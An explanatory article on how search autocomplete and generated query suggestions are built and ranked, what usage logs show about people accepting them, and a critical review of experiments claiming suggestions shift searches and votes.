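# Search suggestions and autocomplete: how they shape what people search for, and the evidence of harm

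## What search suggestions are and how they are produced

A search suggestion is a query that a search service proposes to a user. The most familiar kind appears beneath the search box as someone types. For example, a person who enters "san f" into Google may see "san francisco weather" and can choose it without typing the rest. Web search engines, online shops, video sites and social networks all offer suggestions. They save typing, prevent spelling mistakes and help people who know what they need but not how to phrase it. People also see suggestions before they have decided what to look for, so a service that chooses them has some influence over which topics, claims and people its users notice. Some suggestions have been insulting, false or dangerous.

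A claim that search suggestions cause harm needs evidence of what the search box displays and of how the display affects the people who see it. Anyone with a browser can record the suggestions, but measuring their effects usually takes an experiment. Knowing how a service produces its suggestions helps with both.

### Kinds of suggestion

An autocompletion extends the characters the user has typed, which researchers call the prefix. In *A Survey of Query Auto Completion in Information Retrieval*, Cai and de Rijke (2016) give the example of the prefix "information", for which a search engine might offer "information technology" and "information systems". Once the user has typed "information re", the list changes to suggestions such as "information retrieval" and "information report". In practice, services do not always follow this definition. In *AmazonQAC*, Everaert, Patki and colleagues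 (2024) studied 395 million searches on Amazon's shopping site and found that 13 percent of the final queries did not begin with the last prefix the shopper had typed. For example, a shopper might type "ipad ca" and end up searching for "case for ipad".

A related search is suggested after the user submits a query, and usually appears on the results page. Cai and de Rijke give "amsterdam free university" and "amsterdam open university" as examples for the query "amsterdam university". A related search has to be close in meaning to the query but need not start with the same letters.

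Search recommendations require no typing. Google lists trending searches under an empty search bar. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) describes ready-made queries that viewers can tap, which appear over some TikTok videos or at the top of the comments. *TikTok's suggested search problem*, an article in the newsletter Embedded, reports on a query attached to one person's video that led viewers to believe a different creator had lost her baby, who was in fact healthy.

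A generated suggestion is written by a language model, whereas a conventional system picks suggestions from past queries. An autocompletion can also be a generated suggestion, because the term describes where the suggestion comes from. *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by engineers at Apple, gives the example of the prefix "apps take me to the moo" typed into a search for mobile apps. A log of past queries may contain no suitable completion, but the paper's model suggests virtual-reality simulations and space-exploration apps.

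### How suggestions became the default

Word completion is older than web search. Cai and de Rijke trace it to a 1968 method that let programmers enter commands with fewer keystrokes, and to aids that helped people with physical disabilities type faster. Google released Google Suggest on 10 December 2004 as an optional experiment in Google Labs. The engineer Kevin Gibbs built it in the fifth of working hours that Google let employees spend on their own projects. Gibbs (2004), in *I've got a suggestion*, recommended it for easier typing and as a way to "learn about things you haven't dreamt of". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Suggest Beta* (2004), the suggestions drew on the overall popularity of searches and ignored the user's own history.

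Google was not the first search engine to offer drop-down suggestions, as several others already had them in 2004, according to Search Engine Land's *Google.com Finally Gets Google Suggest Feature*. Over the next four years Google added the feature to its browser toolbar, Maps, News, YouTube and some phones. In late August 2008 it began to put suggestions on its home page, where people who had never opened Google Labs would see them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Suggest Becomes Search Default* (2008) reported the change on 26 August. Microsoft's Live Search still had no drop-down list then, though it displayed related searches beside some results.

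Search recommendations came later. By January 2024, TikTok's were prominent enough that creators were complaining that the phrases had little to do with their videos, according to Business Insider's *Why TikTok's suggested search terms are spreading influencer drama* (2024). TikTok says the phrases come from viewers' comments and from common searches that people make after watching the video.

Google has changed how it describes autocomplete. Gibbs promoted it partly as a way to discover new things. In 2018, Google said it calls autocompletions "predictions" because they help people complete a search they already intended, and are not there "to suggest new types of searches to be performed". Whether they only anticipate searches or also prompt them is an empirical question, whatever Google calls them.

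### From the query log to a short list

The core of the classic autocompletion method has stayed the same for many years. *DocQAC* (Mehta, R V and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fast lookup in a tree of stored queries, followed by a ranking by popularity.

Search services usually take suggestions from the query log, their record of the queries users have entered. According to *Context-Sensitive Query Auto-Completion* (Bar-Yossef and Kraus, 2011), large search engines extract the most frequent queries from the log ahead of time, while smaller engines, which have too little traffic for that, take prominent phrases from the documents they search. *Efficient and Effective Query Auto-Completion* (Gog, Pibiri and Venturini, 2020) describes eBay's system, which uses a log of several million past queries and includes a query only if searching for it returns something relevant. *Reducing Misinformation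 in Query Autocompletions* (2020) tests the text of links between web pages as an alternative source. In a trial on queries from 2006, link text predicted queries of two words or more better than the log did, but shorter queries worse.

A search service has a few milliseconds to find the stored queries that match what someone is typing. It therefore keeps them in a prefix tree, a structure in which each character leads to the characters that can follow it. In an example from Everaert and colleagues, when a shopper types "to", the service follows the path from "t" to "o" and finds every stored query that starts with those letters, including "toaster" and "toilet paper". The structure is fast enough for eBay's system to answer about 135,000 requests a second on one 80-core machine running at half capacity.

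Matching usually yields far more queries than the screen can hold, so the service ranks them. The standard rule is most popular completion. Let p be the prefix, let C(p) be the set of logged queries that begin with p, and let f(q) be the number of times the query q occurs in the log. Then

score(q) = f(q) / Σ f(q′), where the sum runs over every query q′ in C(p),

and the query with the highest score goes to the top. The score estimates the chance that a person who has typed p is on the way to typing q. It rests on the assumption that people will go on searching as they have searched so far. Cai and de Rijke write the formula with the total for the entire log below the line. That shrinks every score in the list by the same factor and leaves the order as it was.

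Past popularity is sometimes a poor guide, so services adjust the ranking for time, place and user. Cai and de Rijke show that searches for "MH17" jumped when the airliner with that flight number crashed in July 2014, while searches for "movie" rise and fall weekly and those for "new year" yearly. A ranking based on years of accumulated counts would place a breaking story too low, and one remedy is to count only recent searches. Suggestions also vary by place. In a 2020 explanation, Google compared the lists for "driving test" in California and Ontario, which named different locations and used the local spelling of "center" or "centre".

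A user's recent searches help most when the user has typed very little. Bar-Yossef and Kraus give an example: if someone types "am" just after searching for Richard Nixon, "american presidents" is a better guess than "amazon". They tested the idea on a public log of searches from the internet company AOL. A system scored 1 point if the person's query came first in its list, half a point if it came second, a third of a point if it came third, and so on. After a single character, ranking by popularity alone averaged 0.187. A ranking that combined popularity with similarity to the person's recent queries improved the average by 31.5 percent. Similarity alone failed almost completely when the person had changed the subject. Google's ranking ignored personal history in 2004 but now takes a user's past searches into account.

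The service also filters the list, removing or blocking suggestions under a rule. Google does this with software, and by hand for what the software misses. The service then shows a limited number of the remaining suggestions. In 2018 Google typically displayed up to ten on a desktop computer and up to five on a phone. In 2016 Cai and de Rijke counted four on Google and Baidu, eight on Bing, and ten on Yahoo and Yandex.

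### A worked example

Suppose a query log holds 1,000 searches that begin with "why are cats" and end in one of three ways, and the search box has room for two suggestions. These figures are invented.

| Logged query | Count, f(q) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| why are cats so cute | 400 | 400/1,000 = 0.40 | displayed |
| why are cats scared of cucumbers | 350 | 350/1,000 = 0.35 | displayed |
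| why are cats evil | 250 | 250/1,000 = 0.25 | not displayed |

Suppose another 1,000 people with the same mix of interests type "why are cats". All of them see the question about cucumbers, although only 350 were going to ask it. None of them see "why are cats evil", although 250 had it in mind and it is only 100 searches behind in the log.

The visibility that suggestions confer is how likely people are to notice a topic, claim or person because the search box displays it. A query ranked just below the last slot gets no such visibility, so a small change in popularity near that point can matter a great deal. For example, another 101 searches for "why are cats evil" would put it ahead of the query about cucumbers. Such small margins are one reason people try to manipulate the list. Once displayed, a suggestion may also keep its slot more easily, since everyone who clicks on it adds to its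 count in the log.

The other steps of the process can also change the result. If the service counted only the past week's searches, and a video of a vicious cat had just been widely shared, "evil" might come first. If a filter blocked the cucumber question, "evil" would move up to take its place.

The formula determines only what the search box displays. A ranking doesn't show whether people read the second suggestion, whether someone looking for cute cats ends up reading about cucumbers, or whether anyone comes to believe that cats fear cucumbers.

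### Why the list is not "what most people search"

For years Google answered complaints about offensive autocompletions by saying that they reflected what people searched for, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete*. One problem with that description is that most people may be searching for something other than the top suggestion, as in the cat example, where it accounted for 40 percent of searchers. The comparison also covers only queries with the same opening, so someone who types "are cats evil" or "evil cats" adds nothing to the count for "why are cats evil", despite asking much the same thing. And f(q) counts searches, so one person who searches ten times can weigh as much as ten people who search once.

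Everaert and colleagues tested how often autocomplete suggestions include the query a person goes on to enter. They ranked queries by popularity using a month of Amazon searches, then tried the ranking on 20,000 prefixes that shoppers typed in the following two weeks. The shopper's eventual query was among the ten suggestions 25.3 percent of the time. Amazon's live system is presumably better than this baseline, and the best model in the study, a language model that also received the shopper's recent searches, reached 37.0 percent. Everaert and colleagues estimate that no system could exceed about 70 percent, because many prefixes fit too many queries. Autocomplete therefore often shows a person other people's searches that they had no plan to enter, which gives it the potential to influence them.

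Adjustments and filters make the list differ further from a ranking of searches by popularity. Google can leave out a very common query because a rule bars it, or include a less common one because interest in it is rising. On its current help page, Google states that autocomplete "doesn't simply display the most common queries" on a topic and warns against comparing the list with Google Trends, its tool for measuring the popularity of searches.

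Some suggestions are not past queries. Mitra (2020), in *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval*, generates extra candidates by attaching popular query endings to what the user has typed, which can produce a query nobody has searched for before. Google does something similar with long queries. For example, it offers the ending of "the name of the thing at the front of a ship" because many people have typed "the front of a ship", though few have typed the whole query. Google also draws on word patterns across the web.

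A query also doesn't show what the searcher believes. A person may type "why are cats evil" because they think cats are evil, as a joke, or to find a half-remembered article with that title. Google defended itself in 2018 by arguing that shocking predictions sometimes come from people looking for specific, harmless content. This is a fair point, but people who see a suggestion can't tell why others searched for it.

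### Suggestions that a language model writes

The classic method produces few suggestions for a rare prefix because the log contains few queries that complete it. Language models can continue any text, so they can always suggest something, but they can also suggest things that do not exist or that no responsible service would display. Yuan and colleagues built a system for mobile app search that aims to match a language model's coverage without these faults.

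When a user types a prefix, the system looks up frequent completions in the search logs, as the classic method would, and searches the app catalogue for items that might satisfy the request. It puts the results into a prompt, along with the apps' descriptions and ratings and data on how often past queries led users to act on a result. A language model then writes the whole ordered list at once, so it can avoid near-duplicates such as "workout apps for women" and "women workout apps". Classic ranking can suggest both because it scores each candidate separately.

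For the most common prefixes, a large model generates the lists of suggestions in advance and the service stores them. A smaller model generates the rest on demand, in about a tenth of a second.

Training had two stages. The model first learned from about 50,000 example lists, which a larger model had drafted and revised in response to criticism from yet another model. Then the authors scored the trained model's own lists for a reward and taught it to prefer, between two lists for the same prefix, the one that scored higher. The reward for a list S and a prefix p is

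R(p, S) = format × (w₁·relevance + w₂·engagement + w₃·safety + w₄·catalogue + w₅·context + w₆·diversity).

The engagement term estimates whether users will act on the suggestions. The catalogue term checks that each suggestion leads to actual results, and the context term checks that the retrieved material supports it. The operator sets the weights w₁ to w₆ according to business needs and goals for the user's experience. Format is 1 if the software can read the list and 0 if it cannot, so a malformed list gets a total score of zero. Safety is only one term in the weighted sum, so a list that scores poorly on safety can in principle offset this with a high engagement score, though the safety check is also used to screen the training data.

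The paper illustrates the purpose of the safety term with the prefix "i feel deep depression", for which its system suggests mental health support and crisis hotlines. Suggestions drawn from a search log would instead be whatever earlier users had typed after those words.

In a test on 50,000 prefixes from real traffic, the older system, which ranked past queries, returned at least one suggestion for 84.6 percent of requests, and the new system did so for 93.0 percent. A safety classifier flagged at least one unsafe suggestion in 0.37 percent of requests under the older system. Filling out the older system's lists with suggestions from a simpler generative model raised that rate to 0.79 percent. The rate for the new system's large model was 1.01 percent before the reward training and 0.65 percent after it.

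Training removed about a third of the flagged cases, but the generative system still had a higher rate than the older, log-based one. Wider coverage explains only part of the gap. Counting only the lists each system displayed, the rate works out at 0.70 percent for the new system and 0.44 percent for the older one. One weakness of the comparison is that the classifier that counted the unsafe suggestions also supplied the safety reward, so the model was trained on the same measure used to evaluate it. All of these figures omit any harm the classifier cannot recognise.

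In a test on 10 percent of live traffic, the new system cut the characters people typed by 5.44 percent and raised the rate at which they took suggestions by 3.46 percent. A separate comparison by human raters points to a tension between uptake and quality. On a scale where 1 is a slight preference and 2 a strong one, raters favoured the new lists over the old by 0.69 when the training reward left out engagement, meaning what people click, and by 0.40 when it included engagement.

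Google has moved in the same direction. Its redesigned search box, which began to roll out on 19 May 2026 according to 9to5Google's *Google gets ‘intelligent’ Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026), expands as the user types longer questions. In *A new era for AI Search*, Google says the box will also help users formulate those questions, through "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete". These suggestions are probably generated, but Google does not explain in the announcement where they come from, how it ranks them or which filters apply. In 2018, the stated purpose of autocomplete was to help users finish a search they already intended. A system that helps users formulate a question has more influence over what they ask.

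### The kinds of harm

Critics of search suggestions have raised five main concerns. Suggestions can stereotype a social group, for example by completing a question about a nationality with an insult. They can defame a person by putting the name of a crime beside that person's name, whether or not anyone who typed the words believed them. They can spread misinformation when many people search for a rumour, because users may take a suggestion as fact. They can lead people, including children and people in distress, to dangerous or sexual material they were not looking for. Finally, filters can block useful suggestions, as Google concedes its own do, especially for people's names, and users cannot see what is missing.

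## What usage records show about following suggestions

Most of the harms critics describe depend on people noticing a suggestion, and many depend on people following it. Search companies can record every suggestion their users accept, but they publish little about it. The best-known figure is from 2018, when Google wrote that autocomplete reduces typing by about 25 percent on average. Google didn't explain how it calculated the figure, which measures keystrokes and doesn't show how many people accepted a suggestion. To study that, researchers have used the few query logs that companies have released, eye-tracking and small field studies.

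### When people take a suggestion

*On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues, 2014), the first large study, came from Microsoft and analysed about 1.6 million queries entered on Bing in the first week of February 2014. Users most often accepted a suggestion after typing slightly more than half of the query. About 38 percent of acceptances came just after the last letter of a word, and almost another 15 percent came after the space that follows it, so more than half the time the user had finished a word and the suggestion added new ones. For example, someone who types "why are cats" has chosen a subject, and the list offers "cute" or "evil" to complete the question.

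Other patterns in the Bing log relate more to effort. Within a word, people accepted suggestions most often after typing three letters. They also accepted more often when the next key they needed was farther from the last one they had pressed, and acceptance was most common around the part of a word that is hardest to spell. A substantial number of people typed the whole query and then picked it from the list.

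In Amazon's log from a decade later, Everaert and colleagues found that shoppers selected a search at about the same point, after typing about 48 percent of it. Shoppers also typed less steadily than is usually assumed. In nearly 38 percent of cases, they went back to delete or replace something, usually because of a misspelling. The data cover American shoppers in September 2023 and leave out any search that appeared in fewer than four sessions. A popularity list is least likely to contain those rare searches, so the shoppers who made them probably had to type more.

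Niu and Kelly (2014), in *The use of query suggestions during information search*, reanalysed a laboratory study in which 23 undergraduates researched four topics on an experimental search system. The less expert searchers used more suggestions and saved more documents. Participants also used more suggestions late in a search and on difficult topics. The sample is too small to settle much, but if the pattern holds more widely, people follow suggestions most when they are least able to judge them. Elsweiler (2026), in *From Tool to Teacher*, argues that autocompletion guides novices towards a query without explanation or feedback, but the paper is conceptual and has no new usage data.

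### How much position matters

On Bing, people used the second suggestion less than 40 percent as often as the top one. This may be because the ranking is good and the top suggestion is usually the one people want, or because people favour the top place whatever is in it. Mitra and colleagues could not separate the two effects using the log.

In a laboratory study, *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*, Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues (2014) gave 25 people 14 search tasks, such as finding the height of Machu Picchu above sea level, and recorded where they looked. In about half of the searches, participants saw a commercial search engine's suggestions in their normal order. In the rest, the server shuffled the suggestions at random, and no participant noticed.

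Participants hardly looked further down the list when the suggestions were shuffled, even though the best query could be lower. They looked at the top suggestion for an average of 555 milliseconds in the normal order and 524 in the shuffled order, compared with 24 for the lowest suggestion in the normal order. They accepted the top suggestion in 16.3 percent of searches with the normal order and 16.9 percent with the shuffled order, so a randomly chosen suggestion did as well in first place as the one the search engine had judged best. This is the clearest evidence in the usage literature that rank affects which query people submit, although it comes from 25 people answering questions that someone else had set.

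The shuffled order did have drawbacks. When participants opened any results, they opened about 17 percent more pages. The estimated chance of using a suggestion fell from 29 to 19 percent, though a difference that large would occur about one time in 13 even if the order had no effect.

Gaze and acceptance fall at different rates down the list of suggestions. In the laboratory, people looked at the second suggestion for about 88 percent as long as the first. Bing's users, a different population, accepted the second less than 40 percent as often. Many people evidently read suggestions that they never take. When a suggestion is an insult or a false accusation, reading it matters as much as accepting it, since a person can absorb the word "evil" without clicking on it. Researchers who audit suggestions have begun to allow for this. Haak and Schaer's *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query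 Suggestions* weights each suggestion by its rank, so that the second counts for 63 percent as much as the first and the tenth for 29 percent. Gaze in the laboratory fell less than this at second place, but it dropped to about 4 percent of the first for the lowest suggestion.

Nearly all 25 participants looked at the list of suggestions at some point. Twelve were touch-typists, who tended to watch the list as they typed, apparently to check that they were on the right track. Four others watched the keyboard and largely ignored the suggestions.

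### How often people accept

The laboratory estimate of 29 percent applies to the first query a person entered for each task. Few companies have released comparable figures for ordinary use. Mitra and colleagues reported only ratios, because Microsoft treats the absolute rates as proprietary.

A more recent dataset does include a rate, and it is much higher. *Qilin* (2025) covers 57,188 searches by 15,482 users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app where people post notes, photos and videos. It records how each search began:

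| Origin of the search | Share |
|---|---|
| Autocompletion | 50.97% |
| Typed into the search box | 33.70% |
| The user's search history | 5.78% |
| Suggestion on the results page | 3.97% |
| Suggestion inside a result | 3.02% |
| Search filter | 1.37% |
| List of popular searches | 0.63% |
| Other | 0.55% |

Excluding history entries, the app suggested nearly 59 percent of the queries. The researchers say people mostly enter their own queries on general search engines such as Google and Baidu. Xiaohongshu's rate therefore doesn't apply to web search. The sample also doesn't represent the app's users at random, since about 77 percent were women, slightly more than in the app as a whole, and the researchers deliberately kept a portion of searches that triggered a written answer.

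Google's figure of a 25 percent average saving in typing allows a rough guess at how often people accept suggestions in web search. If an accepted suggestion saves about half of the characters, as it appears to in the Bing and Amazon logs, people would have to accept one in about half of all searches to reach that average. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that Google's users mostly type their own queries. But the guess mixes three companies' users, and Google also completes single words, so it may be wrong, and only Google could check it.

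### A browser study with a generated assistant

Most of this evidence concerns autocompletions, but Zerhoudi and Granitzer's *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) tested suggestions that a small language model wrote on the user's own laptop. A browser extension recorded each person's queries, clicks and reading time. One model used these records to predict the person's next step, and the language model turned the prediction into advice. The extension learned from each acceptance or rejection. It gave no advice when the next step looked obvious or when the prediction was little better than a guess.

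Eighteen people aged 21 to 32, recruited at a university, used the extension for three weeks during their normal browsing. In the first week it only recorded what they did, and in the other two it also made suggestions. They accepted 36.4 percent of the suggestions. Their queries averaged 4.1 terms, up from 3.5 in the first week, and their sessions averaged 5.2 queries, down from 6.8. Both changes were statistically significant.

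Zerhoudi and Granitzer compared each person with their own first week instead of using a separate control group, which removes fixed differences between people. But everyone had the baseline week first, so a change in coursework, the novelty of the tool or growing used to being recorded could account for part of the difference. A group that went three weeks without suggestions would have shown such changes.

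Zerhoudi and Granitzer interpret the shorter sessions as a gain in efficiency, but people may also have settled for an answer sooner, and the study did not test whether they found what they needed. The longer queries are also ambiguous, because a person who accepts a generated suggestion submits the model's words. The 36.4 percent is a share of the suggestions offered, by a system that chose when to offer them, whereas the laboratory's 29 percent and Xiaohongshu's 51 percent are shares of searches.

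### The feedback loop

When people accept suggestions, their choices go into the query log, which the service uses to choose the next suggestions. The cat example from the previous section, again with invented figures, shows how this can distort the count. Suppose the box still displays only the questions about cuteness and cucumbers, and 1,000 people type "why are cats". Of these, 300 accept a suggestion regardless of what they had meant to ask, 150 for each question, and the other 700 type their own question.

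| Query | Had it in mind | Typed it | Accepted it | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| why are cats so cute | 400 | 280 | 150 | 430 |
| why are cats scared of cucumbers | 350 | 245 | 150 | 395 |
| why are cats evil | 250 | 175 | 0 | 175 |

The logged share of "evil" falls from 25 percent to 17.5 percent, though nobody's interest has changed. Of the 300 people who accepted a suggestion, 75 had "evil" in mind, but their searches are logged under cuteness and cucumbers.

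These searches put "evil" further behind the cucumber question in the log, from 100 searches to 320. The cucumber question can keep its slot even when people become more interested in "evil". Suppose that among the next 1,000 people, interest in "evil" rises to 360 and interest in cucumbers drops to 240. If they behave the same way, the log gains 252 searches for "evil" and 318 for cucumbers, so the cucumber question extends its lead despite being less popular.

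The distortion in this model has a limit. If 30 percent of people always accept a displayed suggestion, a query that stays off the list is logged at 70 percent of its true share, so "evil" settles at 17.5 percent. Splitting the 300 acceptances unequally, as the evidence on position would suggest, changes the gap between the two displayed queries but not the figure for "evil". This result depends on the assumption that people accept suggestions regardless of what they wanted. If all 300 had picked the question they already meant to type, the log would still show 400, 350 and 250, and the suggestions would only have saved typing. Real behaviour presumably falls somewhere between these two cases, and nobody can tell from the log where.

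A service could reduce the effect by giving less weight to searches that came from the suggestion list. Logs can mark these searches, as Xiaohongshu's do. In its 2018 explanation, Google said its predictions came from real searches on Google and did not mention such a correction.

The loop complicates work for researchers who use suggestions to learn what the public wants to know. *Qbias* (2023), a dataset that includes 671,669 suggestions from Google and Bing on topics in American news, treats them as a proxy for frequent real queries. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) uses suggestions to approximate people's information needs, while acknowledging that people can manipulate them. The approximation is probably good enough for subjects that dominate public attention. It is weakest near the bottom of the list, where a query may remain mostly because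 it was already listed.

### What a log leaves out

A log can't show what a person would have typed without the suggestions. Mitra and colleagues had to assume that each person submitted the query they intended, though they noted that the suggestions had probably influenced it. Most later studies make the same assumption. In the Amazon test described in the previous section, Everaert and colleagues scored each system by whether it predicted the shopper's final search. If the shopper had picked that search from Amazon's own list, a system that predicted it got credit for matching Amazon's suggestion.

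An acceptance rate is a poor measure of influence because it can overstate or understate it. If someone types a whole query and then clicks on the identical suggestion, that counts as an acceptance even though the list didn't change the search. The rate also leaves out people who read a suggestion, like the wording and type it out themselves.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that good queries ranked low in the list look worse than they are in logs recorded while suggestions are running, because few people look at them. They propose that services sometimes vary the order and record the results. This would help separate the effect of the top position from the quality of the suggestion in it. It still wouldn't show what people search for when they see no suggestions, which requires hiding the list from some users chosen at random.

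Usage records contain even less evidence about beliefs. Someone who clicks on "why are cats evil" may come away suspicious of cats, amused, or reassured by the first article, but the log entry is the same in each case. Someone who reads the suggestion, believes it and searches for something else leaves no entry about evil cats. To find out whether suggestions change opinions, researchers have to ask people what they think and compare those who saw a suggestion with those who did not.

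## Experiments on whether suggestions change searches, opinions and votes

Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology in California, ran the best-known experiments on whether suggestions change what people search for and think. He began them in 2016, when critics were claiming that Google hid negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton. He calls the influence of suggestions on opinions the search suggestion effect.

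Epstein (2017) described four experiments on which suggestions people choose in *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) added a fifth, on voting preferences, in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*. The journal article on the series came out in 2024, according to dblp's index page for *Computers in Human Behavior, Volume 160* (2024). Epstein (2023) had already made a manuscript of the article public in *America's Digital Shield*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

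### Which suggestions people choose

The participants were eligible US voters who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. In the first experiment, 609 of them imagined looking up the two main candidates for vice president in 2016, Tim Kaine and Mike Pence. Each person saw two lists for each candidate and said which option they would be most likely to click. Each list had four suggestions and a space to enter a different query. The two lists differed in one suggestion, which was negative in one list ("Tim Kaine scandal") and neutral in the other ("Tim Kaine office").

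The later experiments varied the position of the negative suggestion, the words used, and the length of the list. The table's last column gives the share of choices the negative suggestion would get if people picked at random.

| Experiment | People | Negative suggestion | Share choosing it | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 609 | "scandal" | 41.6% | 20% |
| 2 | 1,126 | "scandal", position varied | 45.0% | 20% |
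| 3 | 542 | "suicide" | 45% | 17% |
| 4 | 302 | "execution" or "racism" | 37% | 21% |

In every experiment, participants chose the negative suggestion far more often than they would have by chance. In the second experiment, they chose it most often when it was at the top of the list, where nearly half selected it. Participants also chose negative suggestions more often for the other side's candidate. In that experiment, liberals chose "scandal" 48.7 percent of the time for Pence, a Republican, and 30.0 percent for Kaine, a Democrat, while conservatives chose it 24.0 percent of the time for Pence and 51.0 percent for Kaine.

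Epstein reports that undecided voters in the first experiment chose the negative suggestion 14.8 times as often as the neutral one, and the summary of the 2018 paper makes a similar claim of 10 to 15 times. The 14.8 figure is weaker than it looks because it comes from 57 choices of "scandal" and 4 of "office", so a few more choices of "office" would have cut it sharply. The reported percentages also correspond to only about 110 choices, though the 155 undecided participants should have made 310. The ratio was 5.8 for all participants, and 2.6 in the second experiment, which had several neutral words for comparison.

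Negativity may not be the only reason people chose the negative suggestions. They would expect a story from "Tim Kaine scandal" but not from "Tim Kaine office". The third experiment partly controlled for this. Epstein took words from a database that rates how pleasant, exciting and common they are, and matched the alternatives to "suicide" on excitement and frequency. But the question was about Donald Trump's grandfather, and the alternatives included words like "fashion" and "holiday". A suggestion that he may have killed himself is more informative than one about his holidays to someone who knows nothing about him.

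Research outside the laboratory supports the general idea that negative words attract clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Replication Report "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, report that another team reproduced their finding that negative language increases the reading of online news, and that it held up under different statistical methods. That research covered news and did not measure the size of the effect in search boxes.

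The fourth experiment doesn't support Epstein's other conclusion, that a search engine has the most control over what people search for when it shows four suggestions, the number he pointed out Google displayed on computers for several years until 2017. Participants chose the negative suggestion most often when the list had two suggestions (51 percent), compared with 39 percent for four and 23 percent for eight. Epstein arrived at four by combining these falling percentages with the rising chance that people click any suggestion at all, after rescaling each as a percentage of its own maximum. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the experiment tested only lists of two, four and eight suggestions.

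All four experiments measured what people said they would click when a researcher gave them the subject and asked them to read the list. People who use a search engine usually have a purpose, and in Bing's logs they most often took a suggestion after typing half of the query. Someone looking for Kaine's voting record has a reason to ignore "scandal", but the participants had no such reason. The experiments are good evidence that a negative suggestion attracts curious people with no particular question, but much weaker evidence of how often it diverts people who are looking for something specific.

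### The voting experiment

In the fifth experiment, Epstein's team tried to find out what happens after people click a suggestion. Participants read a paragraph of about 140 words on each of two candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010, Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, and said how they would vote. The team chose a foreign election so that participants would be undecided, and excluded anyone who knew much about the candidates.

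Participants then used Kadoodle, an imitation of Google. Most saw one candidate's name in the search box, with four suggestions beneath it, and had to click one. All participants then had up to 15 minutes to read 30 real search results, which ran either from the pages most favourable to Abbott to those most favourable to Gillard, or the reverse. The team had decided in advance that clicking a positive suggestion about Abbott would put the pro-Abbott pages first, and clicking a negative one would put the pro-Gillard pages first. Afterwards, participants said again how they would vote.

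The 2018 paper covers 661 people and the later manuscript covers 340. Data collection for the 340 began on the day Epstein submitted the summary of the earlier results, so these seem to be two separate runs of the same design. The table gives the results for the 340, with vote counts derived from the published percentages and significance tests.

| What participants saw before the results | People | Votes for the candidate before | Votes after | Reported shift |
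|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 83 | 48 | 67 | +39.6% |
| Four positive suggestions | 91 | 45 | 67 | +48.9% |
| Four negative suggestions | 82 | 37 | 22 | −40.5% |
| Three positive and one negative | 84 | 40 | 37 | −7.5% |

"The candidate" here means the one named in the search box or, for people who saw no suggestions, the one the results favoured. The pattern was much the same in the earlier run, where the shifts, in the same order, were 37.1, 35.6, −43.4 and 1.8 percent.

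People who saw no suggestions and people who saw four positive ones read the same results in the same order. If the suggestions had persuaded anyone by themselves, the second group should have moved further, but it moved slightly further in one run and slightly less far in the other. The researchers expected the groups to match because they designed the suggestions to influence votes by determining which results people read. No group saw biased suggestions followed by balanced results, so the experiment can't show whether reading a suggestion changes anyone's opinion.

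The most informative comparison is between four positive suggestions and three positive suggestions with one negative. The single negative suggestion drew 45.2 percent of the clicks and sent those people to results that favoured the opponent. The net shift in that group was near zero, but 25 of the 84 people changed their vote, 14 away from the named candidate and 11 towards. One suggestion therefore had a large effect on what people read, which in turn had a large effect on how they said they would vote.

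### What the percentages mean

Epstein calls the reported shift "vote manipulation power". If p is the number of people in a group who favour the candidate beforehand and p′ is the number afterwards, then

shift = (p′ − p) / p × 100.

Suppose 100 people are split 50 to 50, and after searching, 67 favour Abbott. The shift is (67 − 50) / 50 × 100, or 34 percent, although only a net 17 people changed sides. The 34 percent equals Abbott's winning margin, 67 minus 33, only because the group started evenly split. If Abbott had gone from 10 supporters to 20, the shift would be 100 percent, but only a net 10 people would have changed sides and Abbott would still lose 80 to 20.

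In the group with the 48.9 percent shift, the candidate gained 22 votes among 91 people, so the shift represents 24 percent of the group rather than 48.9 percent. These people had also said they knew almost nothing about either candidate, so the result can't apply to an electorate in which most voters have already decided.

The claim that hiding negative suggestions can turn an even split into more than 90 to 10 comes from adding two shifts that happened in different groups and in opposite directions. The 2018 paper adds the 35.6 percent shift towards the candidate after positive suggestions to the 43.4 percent shift away after negative ones, and treats the total of 79.0 as a winning margin of almost 80 points. Starting from an even split, the first shift gives the candidate 68 votes in 100 and the second gives 28. A search engine that could choose between the two treatments could therefore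 decide whether the candidate wins by 36 points or loses by 43. The 79 points are the difference between those two results, neither of which is close to 90 to 10.

The later manuscript reaches 88.5 by adding the figures for a different pair of groups, 39.6 and 48.9. Both groups moved towards the favoured candidate, and one of them saw no suggestions. The choice of groups may be a mistake, since the pair used in 2018 would give 89.4 with the new figures, but that total has the same fault. The favoured candidate's highest share in any group of the second run was 81 percent, among people who saw no suggestions and had leaned towards that candidate from the start.

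Adding the shifts might be defensible if a search engine showed the same voter flattering suggestions about one candidate and damaging ones about the other, but the experiment didn't test that combination. On the manuscript's figures, the first set of suggestions would move an even split to about 74 votes in 100. To reach the claimed result, the second set would then have to win over 20 of the 26 people the first had failed to persuade.

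Comparing the groups that saw a negative suggestion with those that didn't gives a better estimate of the effect of hiding one, and it doesn't require adding figures together. From an even split, the candidate would end with 74 votes in 100 if all four suggestions were positive and 46 if one was negative. In the earlier run the figures would be 68 and 51, which is also a large difference.

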